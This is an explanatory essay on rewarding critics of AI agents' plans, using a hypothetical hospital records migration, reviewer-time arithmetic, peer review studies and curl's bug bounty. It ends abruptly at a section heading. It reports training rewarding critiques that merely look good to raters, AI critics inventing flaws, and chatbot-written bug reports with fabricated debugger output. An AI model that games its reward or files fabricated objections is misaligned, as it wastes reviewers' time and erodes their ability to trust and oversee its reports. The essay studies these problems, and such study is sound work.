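# Rewarding critics of AI plans for real flaws rather than noise

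## What counts as a real flaw in an AI plan, and what counts as noise?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that can use software tools and carry out a task in many steps with little help. For a large task, the agent often writes a plan first, which a person then approves, changes or rejects. Some plans are too long or too technical for that person to check. One remedy is to ask someone else to look for flaws.

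The planner is the AI system that wrote the plan. The critic, a human expert or a second AI system, looks for flaws and files objections, each claiming that one thing is wrong. The reviewer is the person who reads the objections and decides what to do about the plan. What the critic gains by objecting matters a good deal, because many worthless objections can hide a serious flaw about as well as silence can.

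### Why a reviewer wants a critic

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

People who read only an agent's plan, or a summary of its work, can miss a choice that matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that software developers check the plan instead of the code because they assume the agent will stick to its plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population that the analysis describes. Dropping them may be reasonable, but the user would want to know, and the evidence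 is scattered across messages, tool results and files.

Looking closely at a plan does not reliably protect the reviewer either. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. People who took part in the planning and execution could repair imperfect plans and fix errors. But taking part did not bring their trust in line with whether the outcome was right, and in some tasks it made the plan worse. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

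Some evidence suggests that a critic helps. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had added to mislead. The practice has also spread without much theory behind it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who draw up a plan with several agents and use the disagreements to find gaps and weak assumptions.

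### Four kinds of objection

Suppose that an AI agent writes a 60-step plan to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, call such a move "remarkably complicated", given the many connections to areas such as the laboratory and radiology. This plan is imaginary, and it has four things seriously wrong with it:

- Step 17 matches patients by name and date of birth alone, so two people who share both will end up with one record.
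- Step 23 copies allergies that staff picked from a menu and drops those that they typed in by hand.
- Step 34 closes the old link to the laboratory, but the first test of the new link comes at step 39.
- Step 58 erases the old database before anyone has compared the two systems.

Each of these is a material flaw, meaning that it is real and would change the plan or the reviewer's decision if the reviewer knew of it. The laboratory flaw is harder for a critic to catch because neither step is wrong by itself. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the paper on that work, says that it did not address errors spread over many parts of an answer.

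Flaws like these do occur. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, lists mismatched patient records among the results of changing systems. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new allergy lists of 197 patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, a year after a children's research hospital switched systems. They found discrepancies for 72 patients (36.5%), and the new system wrongly showed three patients as not allergic to penicillin. But some of the discrepancies were probably improvements. Of the 18 patients who answered a message from the hospital, 17 confirmed the allergies on file, which suggests that the old list was incomplete. A critic who objected to every difference would therefore probably be objecting to some corrections.

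A nitpick is an objection that is true but too minor to change anything. "Step 41 calls the radiology department by its old name" is a nitpick if everyone at the hospital knows which department it means. Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends that code reviewers label a minor point "Nit" if it "won't hugely impact things", and warns that without labels the author may take every comment as an order.

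An invented flaw is a problem that the critic reports but the plan does not have. For example, the critic might write that the plan includes no backup of the old database, when step 12 is a full backup. Researchers usually call this a hallucinated problem when the critic is an AI. Refuting such an objection takes much longer than writing it, because a reviewer who doubts that something is missing may have to search all 60 steps for it.

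Repeats are hard to spot when they describe a new consequence of a flaw already reported. Suppose a critic has objected to step 23, which is a material flaw, and then adds that the pharmacy's penicillin warnings will fail after the switch. That consequence is real, but the same repair to step 23 fixes both problems, so the second objection adds nothing. Noise consists of nitpicks, invented flaws and repeats.

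HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders who report security flaws), sorts reports in much the same way. Its *Report States* includes separate labels for vulnerabilities that the customer has fixed ("Resolved"), valid information that requires no action ("Informative"), reports with no valid issue ("Not Applicable") and repeated reports ("Duplicate"). HackerOne also counts two reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves both.

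It is hard to separate material flaws from nitpicks, because both are true. Accountants have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI. Under the old international standard, information was material if leaving it out or misstating it "could influence" the decisions of people who read a company's accounts. Critics of that wording pointed out that almost anything could influence somebody. IASB's *Definition of Material* (2018), from the board that writes the standards, changed the test to "could reasonably be expected to influence", and the board declined a request to raise it further, to "would". Under the new definition, a company also fails the test if it obscures material information, for instance by burying it among immaterial information. Nitpicks in a critique of an AI plan can hide real flaws from a reviewer in the same way.

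In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a program that scans code for likely mistakes. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that they reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. Google's engineers later adopted the term "effective false positive" for any warning after which the developer takes no positive action. The term is useful for improving a tool, but it is too harsh as a test of a critic, because it also covers real faults that the developer failed to understand. The flaw in step 23 is still material even if the reviewer misreads the objection and moves on.

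Raters do not always agree on these labels either. In the CriticGPT paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked paid programmers to judge critiques on a form with separate questions about missed severe problems, nitpicks and "fake problems". The raters agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a particular known bug than on whether it contained a nitpick.

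### Precision, recall and the reviewer's ten hours

Two numbers describe how well a critic did on a plan. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are material flaws, and recall is the share of the plan's material flaws that the critic reports:

precision = material flaws reported ÷ objections filed

recall = material flaws reported ÷ material flaws in the plan

*The Critique of Critique* (2024) defines precision more loosely, as the share of a critique's claims that are factual. A critic who made forty correct complaints about old department names would score 100% on that measure and 0% on the stricter one.

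Recall is hard to measure because, outside an invented example, nobody knows how many material flaws a plan contains. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs, so that they had known flaws to score against. The alternative is to count only the flaws that people have already found, but then a critic gets no credit for finding a new one.

Suppose two critics examine the hospital plan. Critic A raises 100 objections, of which 3 identify material flaws, and Critic B raises 5, of which 2 do. The reviewer has 10 hours and needs 15 minutes to check each objection, so she can check 40. She cannot tell in advance which objections are real, so she checks A's in no particular order.

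| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections filed | 100 | 5 |
| Material flaws among them | 3 | 2 |
| Precision | 3% | 40% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| Time to read everything | 25 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Objections read in 10 hours | 40 | 5 |
| Material flaws found, on average | 1.2 | 2 |

Critic A identifies more of what is wrong with the plan, but the reviewer learns less from it. If she reads 40 objections, each with a 3% chance of being real, she sees 1.2 real ones on average, but the number varies a good deal by chance. There is about a 21% chance that she sees none of the three real objections, and only a 6% chance that she sees all three.

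The number of flaws a reviewer finds depends on her time as well as the critic's skill. If she can read every objection the critic files, she finds every flaw the critic found, so only recall matters. If she cannot, the number she finds is, on average, the number of objections she has time to read multiplied by the critic's precision, and recall does not matter. For the hospital plan, A becomes the better choice once the reviewer can read more than about 67 of its objections, which takes nearly 17 hours. A reviewer with 25 hours should therefore prefer A.

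A's objections are still worth checking. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automatic code reviewer built at OpenAI, defines the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times what it would then save, minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm from a false alarm. If we ignore the harm from false alarms for simplicity, one of A's objections is worth its 15 minutes of checking when a real flaw would cause the hospital more than 500 minutes of work, a little over eight hours. For B the threshold is under 40 minutes. Any of the four flaws would surely exceed both thresholds, so both critics are worth reading, but the reviewer does better to start with B and spend her remaining 8 hours and 45 minutes on A's pile. By the same arithmetic, a nitpick has negative value even when it is certainly true, because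 it saves almost nothing and still takes time to check. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for this reason, and they expect users to bypass a noisy tool.

The reviewer might do a little better by starting with the objections that the critic marks as serious. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined the severity labels that AI reviewers attached when they checked a different model's output. They marked 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of those judged false, some of which may have been real defects. If A's labels were equally informative, a reviewer who read only the objections marked as serious would find about 1.5 material flaws in her 10 hours instead of 1.2. The labels were more informative when a model checked output from the same model, with 54.5% of correct findings and 28.2% of false ones marked as major or critical. Labels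 like these would raise her total to about 1.8, which is still fewer than she finds with B.

Even near-perfect sorting runs into the same limit. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a queue of 720 AI-written answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Even a perfect ranking would leave at least 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unread. Ranking by estimated risk of error left 60.5% unread, so a better error detector could have gained almost nothing. A ranking that also considered how easily each error could be fixed selected about 102 repairable errors for review, compared with 43 for the ranking by risk. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers wrote the rules for what counted as repairable, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a hospital.

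### How reward trains a language model

A human critic can work for money or reputation, and the closest equivalent for an AI critic is the score it receives in training. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and a very large set of adjustable numbers determines how likely each next piece is. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to the same kind of request, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat this process many times.

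People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer, so developers collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and do the scoring. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had it write several critiques of each piece of code and had programmers rate them. They trained a reward model to predict which critiques the programmers would rank highest overall, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored well.

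Whether or not the critic wants a high score, training favours whatever kind of critique scored well, including ones the raters would have marked down if they had had the time or knowledge to check them.

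## Why does paying per flaw bring noise, and paying nothing bring silence?

Suppose the hospital pays a freelance critic $100 for each material flaw he reports. Something in step 29 looks slightly odd to him, and he thinks there is a 2% chance that it is a real flaw. Writing it up takes a minute, which is worth about $1 to him, and he faces no penalty if the reviewer rejects it. On average the objection earns him $2 for $1 of work, so he files it. He does the same with every other unlikely objection that occurs to him.

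### When it pays to object

Call p the critic's estimate of the chance that an objection is real, b what he gains if the reviewer accepts it, c what it costs him to write, and f what he loses if the reviewer rejects it. Filing costs him c every time. It brings him b with probability p and costs him f the rest of the time, so it pays when

p × b > c + (1 − p) × f

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

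p > (c + f) ÷ (b + f)

The right-hand side is the filing threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which the critic profits from submitting an objection. The hospital's critic has b = 100, c = 1 and f = 0, so his threshold is 1%. This assumes the reviewer always judges correctly. If she sometimes accepts a nitpick or an invented flaw, he can profit from objections that are even less likely to be right.

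A penalty raises the threshold quickly. If the critic lost $10 for each rejected objection, his threshold would be 10%, but he would also keep quiet about a real flaw that he thought only 8% likely.

AI tools lower the threshold by reducing the time it takes to write an objection. If a language model drafts the objection and the critic spends only ten cents' worth of time on it, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%. Something like this has happened to bug bounties. NodeBB, which makes forum software, has offered between $64 and $512 per vulnerability since 2017. In April 2026, NodeBB developer julian (2026) described a large increase in reports from people who cannot defend their claims, and linked it to the drop in the ability needed to write one (*Updates to NodeBB's Bug Bounty Program*). The security company Sophos, which offers up to $80,000, had always received few valid reports for each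 invalid one, and according to its *Bug bounties in the mythos era*, AI has made this much worse. For an $80,000 reward, a report that costs $80 to prepare is worth sending if its chance of success is more than one in a thousand. An AI critic in training has a c close to zero, unless its developers reduce its reward for each extra objection.

Money is only part of b. A critic may also want a reputation for spotting flaws, or want to keep patients from harm, and either motive adds to b. Suppose an unpaid critic values preventing a mistake at about $5. With c = 1 and f = 0, his threshold is 20%, so he reports flaws he seriously suspects and leaves out unlikely ones. But if an AI tool cuts his costs to ten cents, his threshold drops to 2%. Ending cash rewards therefore does not guarantee that reports will stop. The curl software project has kept receiving them since it stopped paying in January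 2026.

Other feelings discourage objections. Fear of looking foolish adds to f. The prospect of offending someone powerful with a correct objection lowers b, and once b is smaller than c, the critic stays silent even when he is certain the flaw is real.

The filing threshold applies only to objections the critic already has in mind, and most of the work is finding them, especially when a flaw involves more than one step, like the laboratory one. If an hour of close reading turns up one material flaw on average, that hour earns a paid critic $100 and an unpaid critic only whatever satisfaction he takes in it. An unpaid critic may honestly report everything he notices and still miss most of the flaws because he did not look very hard.

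### What the reviewer would rather receive

The reviewer has a threshold of her own. Call t the cost to her of checking one objection, and V the value to her of learning about a real flaw. By the reasoning that Trębacz and colleagues apply to code comments, she wants only those objections whose chance of being real is above t ÷ V. If her time costs $60 an hour, the 15 minutes she needs for each objection come to $15. For a flaw that would waste five hours of staff time, V is $300 and her threshold is 5%. (If the critic's $100 comes out of her own budget, she gains only $200 from each real flaw and her threshold is 7.5%.)

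When an objection has between a 1% and 5% chance of identifying a real flaw, the critic gains by filing it and the reviewer loses by checking it. More than 95% of these objections are noise.

Suppose the critic has 58 possible objections in his notes. The table shows the average result of filing and checking each group, assuming someone other than the reviewer pays the reward.

| Chance of being real | Objections | Real flaws | Critic's gain from filing | Reviewer's gain from checking |
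|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 1.4 | $138 | $390 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | $54 | $90 |
| 2% | 50 | 1.0 | $50 | −$450 |

The critic files all 58. The reviewer would come out $480 ahead if she received only the first eight, but the 50 long shots arrive mixed in with them, and if she checks everything she comes out $30 ahead. Checking the long shots takes her twelve and a half hours. They contain one real flaw on average, so a rule that kept them out would lose some recall.

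Lowering the cost of writing an objection makes this much worse for her and only slightly better for the critic. If c fell to ten cents, he would also profit from filing 500 more objections, each with a 0.2% chance of identifying a real flaw. He would earn another $50 on average, and she would need 125 hours to find one more flaw.

However, the flaws in the hospital plan would cost far more than $300. If V were $15,000, t ÷ V would be 0.1%, which is lower than the critic's own threshold, so a reviewer with unlimited time would want more objections than the critic files. This is a good argument for generous rewards when a mistake would be disastrous and there are plenty of people to check the reports. But this reviewer has only ten hours, so checking one objection takes time she could have spent checking another. If she could fill her ten hours with objections that each have a 5% chance of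 being real, her threshold would be 5% no matter how large V is.

The critic ignores t because it falls on other people. He spends one minute writing the objection, and the reviewer spends fifteen checking it. Economists call a burden that one person imposes on others an externality. Other critics bear part of it, because their real objections wait longer in the queue. Even a considerate critic would find it hard to take t into account, since he may not know how busy the reviewer is or what else she has to read.

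### Paying for what can be counted

Rewards also affect how the critic divides his time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality, or neglect their machines. The paper's main example is a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents said that teachers would drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed salary would be better. The usual economic models gave this argument little support, because the worker in those models has only one task and a bonus makes him do more of it.

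Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure part of the job well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses. Their proof concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail. His attention is limited, so giving more to speed leaves less for detail. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, and he does not mind how he divides that work between the two. A renovation done with no attention to detail is worthless to the owner.

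With a fixed fee, the builder divides his time as the owner asks, and she gets something of value. If she adds any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on detail, so he puts all his time into speed and the result is worthless. A penalty for speed would be no better than the fixed fee, because he would neglect the schedule entirely and do less work overall. The best bonus is therefore zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

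The result is so extreme because the builder can swap one kind of work for the other without limit. In a milder version of the model, he gives up only some of the uncounted work when he does more of the counted work. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best bonus for one more unit of counted work is then

best bonus = value of that unit − (value of uncounted work × amount of it displaced)

Suppose each extra objection is worth $20 to the reviewer, but writing it takes the critic away from half an hour of close reading, which is worth $30 an hour to the reviewer. The best bonus is $5 per objection, which is $20 minus the $15 of lost reading. If close reading is worth $40 an hour, the best bonus is zero. The same equation can also give a larger bonus, because some work that is counted encourages work that isn't. If a critic has to read the plan closely to write an acceptable objection,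 paying for objections also pays for close reading.

The hospital's critic is in a slightly different position from the builder, because the hospital pays only for objections that the reviewer accepts. This measures quality but takes up the reviewer's time. In an hour of close reading, the critic finds one material flaw on average and earns $100. In the same hour he could write 60 long-shot objections, each with a 2% chance of being real, and earn $120 on average for the 1.2 that are. The reviewer would need 15 hours to check the long shots, compared with 15 minutes to check what he found by close reading.

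A flat fee would remove a critic's reason to prefer reporting unlikely flaws, but it works only if he will read the plan honestly to some extent without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it. A critic who does not enjoy the work at all could take the fee and report that the plan looks fine.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work when some tasks are much easier to measure than others. The employer should give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. A hospital could pay one critic a bounty for flaws that a quick test can confirm, such as a step that drops typed allergies, and pay another a salary to judge whether the whole plan makes sense. They did not study critics, though, and some of the worst flaws may not fit neatly into either job.

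### How much unpaid critics find

Scientific journals have long asked researchers to review papers before publication, usually without pay. Several researchers have tested these reviewers by planting flaws in papers, much as McAleese and colleagues tested AI critics with inserted bugs.

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 (53%) returned a report. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses and the best on five, according to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*.

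They also asked some reviewers to sign their reports and others not to, which is a rough test of whether reputation matters. Signing made no significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found. Reputation could still have an effect, because a signature exposes the reviewer to blame as well as credit and so may add to both f and b. But the result suggests that signing a critique is not enough to make people look much harder.

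Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. Individual results varied a good deal, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a test with nine planted errors in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

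A journal normally asks more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 64% of the errors. Real reviewers would probably find fewer, because they tend to notice the same things. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error they caught most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of deciding which patients received which treatment.

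Unpaid reviewers are not silent. They do find serious errors, so something other than money must make up their b. But almost half of the people Godlee and her colleagues approached sent nothing back, and those who did reply missed most of the planted errors. Both experiments measured recall by counting the planted errors that reviewers found. Neither summary gives the number of unfounded objections, so we can't tell from them whether unpaid reviewers make up for low recall with high precision, as we would expect from the filing threshold.

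Low recall does not prove that lack of pay is to blame either. Reviewers seldom have a study's data or analysis code, and *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they would not realistically have time to check them anyway. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, since biased randomisation is usually visible in a paper's description of its methods. Some reviewers may lack the skill to recognise it, but training does not seem to help much. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, and both had only small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

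How many flaws a reviewer reports may also depend on what the review is for. Journal editors mainly need to know whether to publish, and a reviewer who has found one fatal error can already tell them. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them. Many of the people who spotted it might have seen no point in searching for the other eight errors. The hospital's reviewer wants a repaired plan, so she needs her critic to report all four flaws and would have to say so.

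### What happens when someone pays

*Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a test of paying reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine* between September 2023 and March 2024. The journal alternated every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 for a completed review and offering them nothing. It sent 715 invitations for 131 papers.

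| | No payment | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted the invitation | 48% | 53% |
| Completed a review | 42% | 50% |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

Paying people made them somewhat more likely to finish a review, but the reviews were no better in the editors' opinion. The published version, *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), reports that the editors rated only 205 of the 333 reviews, so the comparison of quality is incomplete. The editors also gave an overall score rather than counting the errors found. Cotton and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on paying reviewers, at an economics journal, where a $100 gift card cut the median review time by eight days.

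Both experiments paid a flat fee for a review, whatever it contained. The results were roughly what one would expect: more people took part or finished sooner, but there was no sign that they worked harder once they had started. Neither experiment tested a reward per flaw. A proper test would send papers with planted errors to three groups of reviewers, paying one nothing, one a flat fee and one a bounty for each error. It would count the planted errors each group found and the unfounded objections it made.

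ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), a project at the University of Bern in Switzerland, pays reviewers according to the errors they find in influential published papers, so far mostly in psychology. University of Bern's *ERROR* lists funding of 250,000 Swiss francs for February 2024 to January 2028. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of the errors, according to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

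This design avoids several of the problems with a plain bounty. The fee pays reviewers to look even if the paper turns out to be sound, and because the bonus depends on severity, they gain less from reporting nitpicks. Judging how serious each error is still takes the project's staff time, but they choose the reviewers, so they can control how many reports arrive and strangers cannot flood them.

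By July 2025 ERROR had published four reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion. Malte Elson, one of its founders, reported these figures in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *The ERROR project*. ERROR had planned to publish about 100 reviews in four years, but at that pace it would publish about 11. The main obstacle seems to be getting permission. Nature Careers reported that, as of August 2024, ERROR had permission to review only 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Researchers who agree to a review may be unusually confident in their work, so one major error in four papers is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

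The first review also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of pay from other factors. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. He found a coding mistake in a figure, overlooked studies and wrongly copied numbers, none of which changed the results. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack said the work was "totally different" from ordinary peer review, because he was checking whether Wessel had done things correctly instead of criticising the design and interpretation. ERROR also requires authors to share their data and code. If its reviewers do find more than journal reviewers, their instructions and access to data and code may explain more of the difference than the bonus does.

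Although Poldrack was paid to review Wessel's survey, he examined only a tenth of its studies. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. Wessel later estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data.

The bonus may also be too small to outweigh the other things a critic could lose. Many people with the right skills are doctoral students or junior researchers. Ian Hussey, another of ERROR's leaders, told Nature Careers that casting doubt on a senior colleague's paper could put them in a difficult position. This risk lowers b because it comes from being right. A junior employee at the hospital who criticised a plan the director had already praised might face the same problem.

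A reader of Gelman's blog had a different worry, that an author could make mistakes on purpose and split the reward with a friend who "found" them. Ruben Arslan, who leads ERROR with Elson and Hussey, replied that the project does not let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that an author would have to hide an error and hope the paper became influential, which seemed to him a bad trade for a few thousand francs.

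## What happened when software projects paid outsiders for bugs?

For years, bug bounties have paid outside critics for each flaw they find, so they offer the longest record of what such rewards do. A company or project publishes a table of rewards and a scope, the list of software that outsiders may test. An outsider who finds what looks like a security flaw sends a report, often through a platform such as HackerOne. In triage, reviewers decide which reports are real, often by trying to reproduce each problem, and judge how serious the real ones are. The developers fix the confirmed flaws, and the outsider receives a reward based on severity. A report that is invalid, out of scope or of negligible impact earns nothing, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues explain in *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025). Its sender loses only a few reputation points and the time spent writing it.

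### curl's bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne. Rewards ran from $500 for a flaw of low severity to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk that Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference. By the time the bounty ended, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For many of those years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme that rewards people who find flaws in widely used free software.

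Stenberg, who posts on social media as bagder, published running totals:

| Date of count | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Spring 2025 | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |

Even in good years, two thirds of the reports were worthless. Stenberg did not mind much at first, because people hoping for easy money sent reports he could dismiss at a glance.

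Chatbots made bad reports harder to dismiss. On 28 December 2023 someone reported a memory error in how curl handles WebSocket, a method of keeping a two-way connection open. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the error, then asked the sender where it was. He received several invented answers, suspected that a language model had written them, and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025 another report described an attack on curl and included output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. Brockmeier writes that the function named in the report did not exist and that the debugger output was fake.

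From the start of 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. At a rate of 5%, the team had to examine twenty reports to find one, compared with about seven at the old rate of 15%, and the bad reports now took longer to refute. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, one of his weekly summaries, Stenberg counted twelve submissions through HackerOne and no confirmed vulnerabilities among them, although he also received some good reports, a few by email.

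People had a financial reason to keep sending chatbot-written reports. If a report took a dollar's worth of effort, even the lowest reward, $500, made it worth filing if it had a better than one in 500 chance of being paid. Stenberg thought the $10,000 prize explained why every report claimed to have found a critical flaw.

By spring 2025 the team had labelled just 11 of the 520 reports "AI slop", its term for worthless machine-written reports, but Stenberg believed AI had misled many other reporters who hid their use of it. He also complained that people argued at length for a finding but would not help fix anything.

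### After the money stopped

curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". The project also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Changing both at once made it hard to tell what effect the money had.

Reports fell at first. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to know whether the drop would last, or whether the change of site had caused it. Some slop had already reached the new inbox. The team soon found that GitHub's system did not suit it, partly because the system had no way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, but it still did not pay for reports.

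Reports from March onward were very different. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and slop was no longer a problem. His latest figure for the confirmed share was 15–16%, at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. A larger share of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs. About a month later, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

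The number of reports doubled and the share confirmed tripled, so curl received about six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. A month later he expected at least 60, more than two thirds of what the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

When someone asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, again as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and the AI had become much better at finding flaws. He asked other free software projects whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby, said they did. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and projects that hadn't seen the trend had less reason to answer.

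### How much the money explains

The curl project began offering rewards for flaws in 2019. It received some noise, but the confirmed share of reports stayed near 15% for more than five years with the rewards in place. That share collapsed when language models made reports almost effortless to write. In terms of the filing threshold, the change was in the effort of writing a report, not in the introduction of rewards.

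Other projects paid for bugs without the same trouble. HackerOne gave Stenberg figures for the last four quarters of the bounty, which showed reports to curl rising sharply while those to comparable programmes stayed flat or fell slightly. These included Ruby, Node and Rails, which are all tools for building websites and other software. Node's rewards came from the same Internet Bug Bounty that paid curl's, so the source of the money cannot explain the difference. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of curl's problem, but he does not know why curl had it worse than the others. One possible reason is that finding a flaw in such a well-known program does more for a reporter's reputation.

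Projects that offer no money can also be flooded with reports. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said that their project had never had a bounty, but its security reports had still risen by 600%.

Stenberg offered a second explanation for the falling share, which was that researchers had already found the easy flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, give some support to this idea. They studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries surged in the first weeks and then declined roughly as

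discoveries per week ∝ 1 ÷ t^0.4

where t is the time since the programme began. By this formula, a programme at ten months makes about 40% as many discoveries as it did at one month. But the decline slows with age, and between the fifth and sixth years it comes to only about 7%. That is far too little to explain why curl's confirmed share fell by two thirds in a single year. The many vulnerabilities that people found in 2026 also show that plenty remained for anyone with better tools.

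curl received more reports than ever after it stopped paying, and more of them were right, so the evidence is even weaker for the idea that unpaid critics stay silent. But these reporters had other things to gain. Stenberg has described a vulnerability in curl as a "feather in the hat" for whoever finds it, and each one receives a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of security flaws. On 10 February 2026, ten days after the bounty closed, a reporter asked MITRE, the organisation with the final say in such disputes, to overrule curl's decision that a flaw he had found did not deserve a CVE. By Stenberg's account, MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project on 24 June. Some reporters also have employers who pay them to look for flaws. An Anthropic employee, using the company's scanning tool, found the most serious curl flaw in three years.

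Better tools probably helped in two ways. They made searching easier, so a small reward in reputation was enough to make it worthwhile. They can also help a reporter check a suspicion before sending it. Suppose he has 50 suspicions, each with a 2% chance of being real, and a tool can test them for a few cents each. On average he ends up with one flaw he can demonstrate and 49 suspicions he has no reason to report. If the test is reliable, it removes the noise without the project having to penalize wrong reports. The same tools make things worse when people use them to write convincing reports that the tools cannot test, which is roughly what happened to curl in 2025.

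### What larger rewards bought at Google

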